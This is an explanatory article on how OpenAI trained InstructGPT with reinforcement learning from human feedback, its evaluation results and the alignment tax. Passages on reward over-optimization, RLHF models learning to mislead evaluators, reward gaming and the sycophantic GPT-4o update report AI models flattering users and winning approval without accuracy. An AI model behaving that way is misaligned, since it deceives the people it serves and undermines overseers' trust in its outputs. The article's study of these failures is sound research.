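# InstructGPT and reinforcement learning from human feedback as an alignment method in 2022

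## What InstructGPT was and how it was trained

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made by further training GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, on human judgments. The models came in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and kept GPT-3's architecture. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the service through which customers send text to its models and get text back, and announced the change in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the full account on 4 March. OpenAI described the work as alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, and said it was the first such research it had applied to a product.

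GPT-3 had trouble following requests because of its pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. A model trained only in this way treats a request as more text to continue. OpenAI illustrated this with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Those lines might plausibly follow the request on a web page, but they don't answer it. InstructGPT's reply began "People went to the moon". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training methods, describes the raw output of pretraining in the same terms, so the problem persisted after GPT-3.

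Customers could work around it by writing a request as the start of a document. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate this with the heading "Baby name ideas for a boy", followed by two names in a numbered list and a "3." for GPT-3 to fill in. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that predicting the next word is very different from "safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform".

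OpenAI's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a reward learned from human judgments. The method dated from about 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used it on simple simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 applied it to text, first to continue passages in a given style and then to write summaries. Ouyang and colleagues followed the procedure from those two papers but applied it to almost anything a customer might ask for.

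That breadth required realistic instructions, but customers seldom sent them to GPT-3 because it handled them badly. OpenAI therefore had its labelers, contractors who wrote example answers and ranked model outputs, write the first prompts. It trained an early InstructGPT on their example answers and released it on the API as a beta in January 2021. Customers who tried the beta in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models, saw a notice that OpenAI might train on their prompts. Those prompts became the main source of data for the 2022 models. OpenAI used at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered personal information out of the training set. It tested the models on prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

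### What the paper meant by "aligned"

Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it acts in line with the user's intentions, both explicit ones, such as the instruction itself, and implicit ones, such as the wish not to be misled or insulted. To make this definition practical, they use the criteria of Askell and colleagues (2021) that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless.

OpenAI then had to turn each word into something it could measure, and each measure left out part of the word's meaning. The main measure of helpfulness was which output labelers preferred. But the labelers had not written the customers' prompts, so the "user's intention" in the data is what a labeler inferred from the prompt alone. Measuring honesty would require comparing what a model states with what it believes, and the researchers had no way to read a model's beliefs. They measured truthfulness instead,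 partly by counting invented details in tasks such as summarization, where the answer should come from the supplied text, and partly with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

Harmlessness was the hardest criterion to assess. Labelers at first marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. For example, a toxic paragraph does damage in a chatbot but may be useful to someone building a toxicity filter. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output would be inappropriate from a customer assistant or denigrated a protected class.

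These criteria can conflict, most obviously when a user asks for something harmful. Labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user when producing the training data, but OpenAI told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps their models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow an instruction even when doing so could cause harm. One would expect this behavior from training data that ranked helpfulness highest.

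### Supervised fine-tuning

Training ran in three steps, and each step had its own set of prompts.

| Step | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From API customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

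In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), labelers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The model learned by next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. The prompts were less varied than 13,000 separately written ones would be, because early in the project labelers wrote general instructions, each with several worked examples, and OpenAI turned each such template into several training items by sampling different sets of examples. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for labelers' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts.

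OpenAI trained the model on this data 16 times. After the first pass, the model was already getting worse at predicting example answers it had not seen, which is usually a sign to stop training. But further passes kept raising both the reward model's scores and the labelers' ratings, so Ouyang and colleagues chose their final supervised models by reward-model score. This is probably because the prediction test measures how well a model guesses one labeler's exact wording, and a model can get worse at that while its own answers improve.

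### The reward model

OpenAI trained a reward model to score answers, because example answers show a model what a good response looks like but not which of its own responses is better. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It was a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with the last layer replaced by one that outputs this score, and OpenAI used it for all three sizes of InstructGPT. A 175-billion-parameter version could reach a lower error, but its training was less stable and it would have required far more compute in the next step.

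The data came from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Stiennon and colleagues had shown their labelers two outputs at a time. Ouyang's team showed between four and nine and asked for a ranking from best to worst, with ties allowed. They did this to collect comparisons faster. A labeler who has read the prompt and all the outputs can rank them with little extra work, and a ranking of *K* outputs contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36.

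Pairs from one ranking are not independent, however. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfitted within a single pass, learning those particular answers and doing worse on new ones. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch, so that the model learned from them in a single update. This also saved computation, because the reward model had to process each answer only once rather than once for every pair.

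For a prompt with *K* ranked answers, the reward model's training minimizes this loss:

$$L = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{(a,\,b)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *a* the answer the labeler preferred, *b* the other answer in the pair, and *r* the reward model's score. The sum runs over all pairs in the ranking, and training averages the result over prompts. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs, so a prompt with 36 pairs does not outweigh one with 6.

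Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other. Then *σ*(1) is 0.73, so the reward model assigns a 73% chance that a labeler would prefer that answer, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the preferred answer scores 1 point lower instead, the reward model assigns a 27% chance to the labeler's actual choice, and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Training shifts the scores to reduce the average loss, and large errors add the most to it. If the wrong answer scores 3 points higher, the loss is 3.05.

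The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting all the scores so that the labelers' example answers averaged 0. Rankings also don't record how much better one answer is than another, so a slight preference and a strong one produce the same data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as a weakness of pairwise comparison.

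### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

The last step needed no new labels. In each episode, the model wrote a single answer to one of about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored it. OpenAI ran 256,000 episodes, or roughly eight per prompt. It trained the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a second network's prediction of it, makes answers that score above the prediction more likely and the others less likely, and limits how much each update can change the model.

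The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, has three terms:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,a}\Big[r(x,a) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log \pi(t)\big]$$

*π* is the model being trained, and *π*(*a* | *x*) is the probability it assigns to answer *a* after prompt *x*. Each *E* is an average, the first over customer prompts and the model's own answers to them, and the second over passages *t* of pretraining text. The first term, *r*(*x*, *a*), is the reward model's score.

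The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It lowers the reward as the answer's probability under the model in training moves away from its probability under the supervised model, *π*₀. The coefficient *β*, set at 0.02, controls the strength of the penalty. The supervised model used here is a variant of the one described above. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for two passes instead of sixteen, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, because this helped PPO.

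That penalty is small even when a given answer becomes much more likely. If the model in training gives an answer 1,000 times the probability that the supervised model gave it, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9 and the deduction is 0.02 × 6.9, or about 0.14 of reward. On the reward model's scale, an answer that scores 0.14 higher than another has a 53% chance of being preferred. But the penalty accumulates token by token. In an answer of 100 tokens, if each token is on average only 1.65 times likelier than before, the deduction is 1 point. The penalty therefore discourages a new way of writing throughout an answer much more than a strong preference for a particular phrase.

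The third term rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, with a weight *γ* of 27.8. OpenAI added it because training without it lowered scores on academic language tests. In the paper, "PPO-ptx" refers to models trained with this term, "PPO" refers to models trained with *γ* at zero, and "InstructGPT" means PPO-ptx unless otherwise stated.

The KL penalty is there to prevent over-optimization of the reward model, which only approximates the labelers' judgments. The reward model was trained on a limited set of answers, most of them written by supervised models, and its scores become less reliable as answers differ more from those. Reinforcement learning searches for the highest-scoring answers, including ones that score high only because of errors in the reward model. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while labelers would find the answers no better, or even worse.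 The penalty limits this by keeping the model being trained close to the supervised model, where the scores are more reliable.

Such a penalty cannot correct errors already present in the labels. When a prompt asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT produced an answer that said the result could not be predicted accurately and then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were partly responsible. They had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, so labelers may have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to score those answers higher.

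Another safeguard is to collect new rankings of the latest model's answers, train a new reward model on them, and run PPO again. Ouyang and colleagues described this loop but made limited use of it, since only some of their comparisons came from PPO models. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, production systems now rarely use just one round.

### What the training cost

All of this took little compute compared with pretraining. Compute is usually measured in petaflop/s-days, each being the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations per second for one day. Ouyang and colleagues reported that training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the 175-billion-parameter supervised model and 60 for the PPO-ptx model, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning, the most compute-intensive part, therefore used about 1.6% as much compute as the original training run.

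OpenAI concluded that fine-tuning, with less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, had little room to teach a model new abilities. It could instead be thought of as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that customers struggled to bring out with prompts. This is plausible, though the small budget only suggests it. Customers' workarounds are more direct evidence, since a well-chosen prompt could get some of the same behavior out of GPT-3 without further training.

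### The models on the API

The models that customers received in January 2022 were updated versions of those in the paper. OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its announcement that it had trained them on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method, which it would describe in a later publication.

*Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the entries for two models from OpenAI's later "Model index for researchers". OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on labelers' example answers and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, a method it called FeedME. It instead trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against reward models learned from human comparisons. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) also lists FeedME for the earlier text-davinci-001.

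FeedME uses human judgments only to select good examples to imitate. It has no step in which a model generates answers and a reward model scores them, so it is not RLHF in the paper's sense. The phrase "slightly different" understated this difference. The name InstructGPT covered both FeedME and PPO models, and anyone who attributed text-davinci-002's habits to reinforcement learning was mistaken, because that model was trained with FeedME. The paper's measurements describe PPO models, and they apply to the API models of early 2022 only to the extent that the two methods produce similar behavior. OpenAI's announcement did not compare the two.

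Developers still use supervised fine-tuning and a reward learned from human preferences, but these are now only part of the training recipe. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from InstructGPT's single pipeline to 2026 recipes in which some developers train many specialist models and merge them into one. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe from Amazon that still starts with supervised fine-tuning and ends with RLHF, but has six other stages of reinforcement learning in between. The team leaves RLHF until last because it expects a model to game that reward more than the others.

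## What the labelers' preference for the smaller model shows

The best-known result of the InstructGPT paper is that labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is about 135 times larger. On the day of the release, OpenAI tweeted that its new models were "better at following human intent than a 100x larger model", as ForkLog reported. That wording is close to what OpenAI measured. A short post from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, described "equal performance" with about 100 times fewer parameters. This overstates the result, because the labelers judged answers to one company's customers, and the small model remained much weaker on tests of ability.

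### How OpenAI measured preference

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after screening them. Researchers checked how often each candidate agreed with them when flagging sensitive text and ranking outputs, with a rough cutoff of 75%. They also graded candidates' answers to delicate prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge.

The test set contained 3,196 prompts from customers who did not appear in the training data. Labelers scored each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (for example, whether it invented facts), and ranked the outputs for each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues then calculated each model's win rate, or how often labelers preferred its output to that of a fixed comparison model. They chose the 175-billion-parameter supervised model for comparison because its performance fell near the middle.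 An equally good model would have a win rate of 50%.

The result for the small model comes from these win rates. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the supervised model more often than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues give no percentage for a direct comparison of the two. They do give direct results for the largest InstructGPT, with 95% confidence intervals:

| 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT against | Labelers preferred InstructGPT |
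|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

A few-shot prompt puts worked examples in front of the request. FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached.

The FLAN and T0 models allow a rough check on whether two models' results against a third predict how they would do against each other. InstructGPT had a win rate of 73.4% against the supervised model, and the FLAN model had 29.8%. If each model had a single quality score, and labelers' choices followed the same function *σ* that the reward model uses, InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time. The direct figure was 78%. For T0, the prediction is 88% and the direct figure was 79%. Both predictions were right about the winner but overstated its win rate by about 9 percentage points. Labelers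 therefore probably preferred the small InstructGPT to the large GPT-3, but by how much is unknown.

### Where the gain came from

Labelers liked plain GPT-3 least, followed by GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt, then the supervised fine-tuned model, and they liked the PPO model best. Adding pretraining text to PPO training made little difference to their preferences.

Two of the researchers, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, each spent only an hour looking for a prompt that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the team used the one that scored highest with the reward model. The prompt cut the large InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 from 5.7 wins per loss to 2.4. InstructGPT's advantage over the supervised model, which shows what PPO added, was about 2.8 wins per loss. The margins of error on these direct comparisons are too wide to rank the prompted and supervised models, so that ranking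 relies on their win rates against the common baseline.

Much of what plain GPT-3 lacked was therefore a cue about what the customer wanted, which fits OpenAI's description of the training as unlocking existing abilities. But labelers still preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT even when the large GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt.

The FLAN and T0 models each trained on about a million examples and performed about as well as prompted GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of tasks. Academic datasets tend to contain tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. InstructGPT had trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts, so this comparison is better evidence for realistic training data than for reinforcement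 learning.

### Checks on the result

OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models to please particular labelers and then asked the same people to judge them, so their preference might not extend to others. To check this, OpenAI hired a second group who had supplied no training data. They came from the same two vendors but did not take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group.

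The researchers also divided the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. These models predicted the preferences of unseen labelers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers in their training data. Guessing would give 50%, and labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. Both checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT merely learned individual labelers' quirks, but neither included people outside this pool of contractors.

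Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts probably also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them as direct instructions for early InstructGPT models. When they repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, the results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

Answer length is harder to rule out as a reason for the preference. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, found that human raters slightly favored the longer of two answers. OpenAI's instructions told labelers to mark down rambling answers, but Ouyang and colleagues did not report win rates adjusted for length.

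Customers' choices provide some independent support. Leike told VentureBeat that customers with access to InstructGPT already preferred it, and about half of the API's traffic went through it before it became the default.

### Preferred does not mean more capable

In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a passage. Without worked examples, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT got 55.2% right. GPT-3 got 54.9% at the same size and 78.1% at 175 billion parameters. Training had made labelers like the small model's answers more, but it barely changed the model's score on this test.

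Results for larger models are more favorable. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which compared models from many developers on common tasks, text-davinci-002 had the best accuracy. A 52-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from Anthropic was in the top three, along with an untuned model ten times its size. The paper presents this as a sign that instruction tuning has broad advantages. But the models also differed in pretraining, and text-davinci-002 was a FeedME model, so its score is not evidence about PPO.

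### Truthfulness

InstructGPT's clearest gain in truthfulness was on tasks with a supplied text, such as summarization. Labelers found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs on these tasks and in 21% of InstructGPT's.

On TruthfulQA, the gain was smaller and depended on whether people or an automatic system scored the answers. Human raters found "small but significant" improvements, except in the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the model that labelers had preferred to the much larger GPT-3. It did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size. Automatic scoring showed much larger gains. It rated 69% of the largest InstructGPT's answers as both true and informative, against 25% for GPT-3. The smallest InstructGPT also outscored the GPT-3 of its size, 28.5% to 19.3%.

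Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. The March 2022 paper nevertheless states that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. The later conference version has only "more often".

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found the opposite effect in other models, using a multiple-choice version of the test. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% after training, and supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop. This shows that preference training doesn't reliably make models more truthful, but it doesn't overturn the 2022 result, because picking an answer from a list is a different task from writing one.

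An answer can read well and sound careful but still be wrong because it accepts a false premise. Ouyang and colleagues asked the largest InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there was no clear answer but many theories: some experts believe that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, while others think it refuels the body. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported these theories and left each person to decide why eating socks mattered to them, but it never questioned whether eating socks was important at all.

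GPT-3 also accepted the premise, writing that eating socks gives a taste of "the essence of enlightenment". So training did not create the error, but made it sound more authoritative. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. Labelers were not supposed to like such answers, because under the instructions for the final evaluation, an output should refute a false premise. The example in the instructions was a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail.

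### Toxicity and bias

OpenAI tested toxicity by having models continue the openings of sentences, many of them offensive, and scoring the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. A higher score means more toxic text. The average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models depended on the instruction:

| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
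| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Use maximally biased and offensive language | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. This advantage disappeared without the request for respect, and InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when prompted to use offensive language. Human ratings confirmed the first two results. InstructGPT's skill at following instructions explains all three results, and it makes the model safer only if the user wants safe text.

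When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 returned a list of similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT suggested hiding items in clothes, switching bar codes and bribing an employee. GPT-3's response was less harmful because it failed to answer the question.

The researchers measured bias using pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail such as "he" or "she", checking how evenly a model divided its probability between them. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 by this measure, and it divided its probability less evenly when the prompt asked it to be respectful. The measure counts any strong preference as bias, whether or not it matches a stereotype. On customers' own prompts, OpenAI found no significant reduction in sexual or violent content, abuse, or denigration of protected groups, all of which were equally rare with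 both models.

InstructGPT won a final evaluation in which labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, a stricter standard than the one used in training. But if few prompts forced a choice between helping and avoiding harm, a high win rate is weak evidence of how the model handles that choice.

### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, rather than to any broader notion of "human values". They describe their labelers as mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Only 19 labelers answered a voluntary demographic survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

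Even this small group agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had one person label most comparisons, so the data rarely showed where labelers disagreed. The reward model learned something like an average of their views. Ouyang and colleagues note that the average may be the wrong target, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group whose views should count for more.

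The researchers' own preferences also influenced the labels. They wrote the labeling instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and selected labelers partly for agreeing with them. For borderline cases, their final instructions asked which output the labeler would rather receive from a customer assistant. That is a sensible test for a commercial product, but there are other ways to define a good answer.

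Customers determined what tasks the models were trained on. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group toward the company's networks. Ouyang and colleagues also warn that customers' interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. For example, a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

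### When approval and accuracy come apart

Later research has concentrated on the more basic problem that people may prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models before and after RLHF. Human approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on question answering and by 14 on programming, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also became more likely to accept wrong answers. Training with a more accurate reward did improve correctness, so the problem was the reward and not reinforcement learning itself.

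Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is the best-studied case. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if labelers tend to favor answers that accept a user's premise, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward agreeing even with false premises. *PARROT* (2025), a benchmark for this behavior, cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which preference models trained on human comparisons favored answers that matched users' beliefs.

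OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

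Before the launch, the few users who tried the GPT‑4o update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called that decision "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior contradicted the company's specification for its models, which has a section against sycophancy. The users' approval was a poor guide to whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended. OpenAI also wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

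Two experiments from 2026 show that people may not benefit most from the chatbot they like most. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to return, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the agreeable one.

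The other experiment, by Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues, had 2,405 participants. Lee (2026) reports in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* that people who talked with a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologize, yet trusted it more. A developer who relied on preference ratings would have chosen the flattering version. These experiments also partly answer the objection by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, that research on sycophancy did not examine how people perceive the answers.

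Human ratings do not always reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate.

Ouyang and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so nobody can tell how much it contributed to InstructGPT's win rates. The effect was probably weaker than in the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's labelers were judging answers to strangers' prompts and had less reason to reward flattery than ChatGPT users rating replies to their own.

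## The alignment tax

An alignment tax is what a developer gives up to make a model aligned. In the narrow sense, it is lost performance on tasks the model could do before. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page uses a wider sense that includes developers' time and extra compute. InstructGPT had a tax in both senses, but Ouyang and colleagues used the term mainly for the narrow one. Reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse at several academic language tests, and they tried to reverse these losses by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage.

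### Where the idea came from

The earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from Paul Christiano's August 2019 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Christiano, who later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer. EA Forum's *alignment tax* page lists a 2017 article by Yudkowsky, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, whose title refers to added time rather than lost ability.

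Christiano distinguished two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get companies and governments to accept it, through persuasion or coordination, and the other is to reduce it until developers would accept it anyway. InstructGPT takes the second approach. Ouyang and colleagues argue that developers may not adopt a method with a high tax, and that lost performance gives people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models.

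Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already measured the narrow tax of prompting. They put 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each request and tested whether their models still wrote correct Python code. Small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. They cautioned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

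Jan Leike later divided the wider sense into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. He suggested measuring the performance tax by the extra computation needed to make up for the loss. If, to match the unaligned model, the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

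Leike also gave DALL·E 2 as an example of the adoption problem. OpenAI launched the image generator with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted the competitors. He acknowledged that the products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the reason.

### What reinforcement learning cost InstructGPT

These scores are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt. PPO is the model trained without pretraining text, and PPO-ptx is the final InstructGPT.

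| Test | Task | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Answer questions about a passage, or recognize that it has no answer | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | Answer questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English | Translate sentences | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation | 0.791 | 0.759 | 0.820 |

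The HellaSwag score is the share of correct answers. The other three scores measure how closely the model's words match a reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

PPO, fine-tuned without pretraining text, lost 18 points on SQuADv2 and a third of its translation score compared with GPT-3. PPO-ptx, which added pretraining text, matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2, beat it on HellaSwag, and recovered about three-quarters of the loss on DROP and translation. Some scores rose even without pretraining text. On RTE, which tests whether a conclusion follows from a passage, accuracy rose from 61% for GPT-3 to 71% for PPO and 77% for PPO-ptx.

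### Why OpenAI mixed in pretraining text

For every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning, OpenAI also trained it on eight passages from GPT-3's pretraining data. With only four passages, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. In preliminary tests, 32 passages led to better ratings from labelers, but training took several times as long. OpenAI chose eight as a compromise, which reduced the performance tax but still doubled the training time and so increased the development tax.

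On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, giving this text a weight of 20 or more restored the SQuADv2 and DROP scores. Higher weights lowered the reward model's score somewhat but hardly changed labelers' ratings. The researchers chose a weight of 27.8 for all three model sizes. Because they used SQuADv2 and DROP to develop the fix, the gains on translation and HellaSwag are better evidence that it works generally.

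Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler solution, which was to strengthen the KL penalty that already kept the model close to its starting point. They tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, without pretraining text and with the penalty measured against GPT-3 itself. Even at 100 times the default strength, the penalty did not restore the SQuADv2 and DROP scores, and it sharply reduced the reward.

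The penalty probably failed because it applied only to the model's answers to customers' prompts. Few of those prompts resembled the tasks in the tests, so the model could stay close to GPT-3 on them and still get worse at translating French. Pretraining text covers far more kinds of writing and trains the model on them directly.

The fix had side effects. Ouyang and colleagues warn that training on pretraining text may make bad behavior more likely if the text contains examples of it. Their TruthfulQA results are consistent with this. By automatic scoring, 75% of the largest PPO model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 69% for the largest PPO-ptx model. At 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 52% and 28.5%. Automatic scoring may exaggerate these gaps, as it did the gains over GPT-3.

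### What the fix left unrepaired

The fix worked less well when the prompt contained no worked examples. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models in that setting:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| HellaSwag | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.807 |

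On DROP, the PPO model scored 14.5 points below GPT-3. Adding pretraining text to PPO training recovered only about 2 of those points, leaving InstructGPT's score 45% below GPT-3's. Reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause, because the supervised model had already lost 11.7 points. The comparison is approximate, since PPO started from a variant of this supervised model. On SQuADv2 and translation, the supervised model lost less than half as much as the PPO model.

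The results for smaller models were worse. On SQuADv2 without examples in the prompt, adding pretraining text changed the scores of the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter models by less than 0.2 points. On DROP, it lowered the 6-billion-parameter model's score from 12.3 to 10.6.

Some of the loss on DROP may be due to answer format. If the reference answer is "25 to 44", a model that writes "People aged 25 to 44" is correct but scores only 75 out of 100 for matching words. The models may have learned to write longer replies from labelers' example answers, and worked examples in the prompt would show them that answers should be short. With such examples, the supervised model scored 35.85 on DROP, slightly above GPT-3, so it had evidently not lost the ability to answer these questions. PPO scored 27.78 even with examples, so its loss is harder to explain by format.

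### Was it a low-tax method?

Ouyang and colleagues call their results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique". This is fair for compute, since the training used less than 2% as much as GPT-3's pretraining. The other development costs were higher. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's, and he wrote that the process took about nine months. He added that most of this cost does not depend on model size, so it takes up a smaller share of the budget for a larger model.

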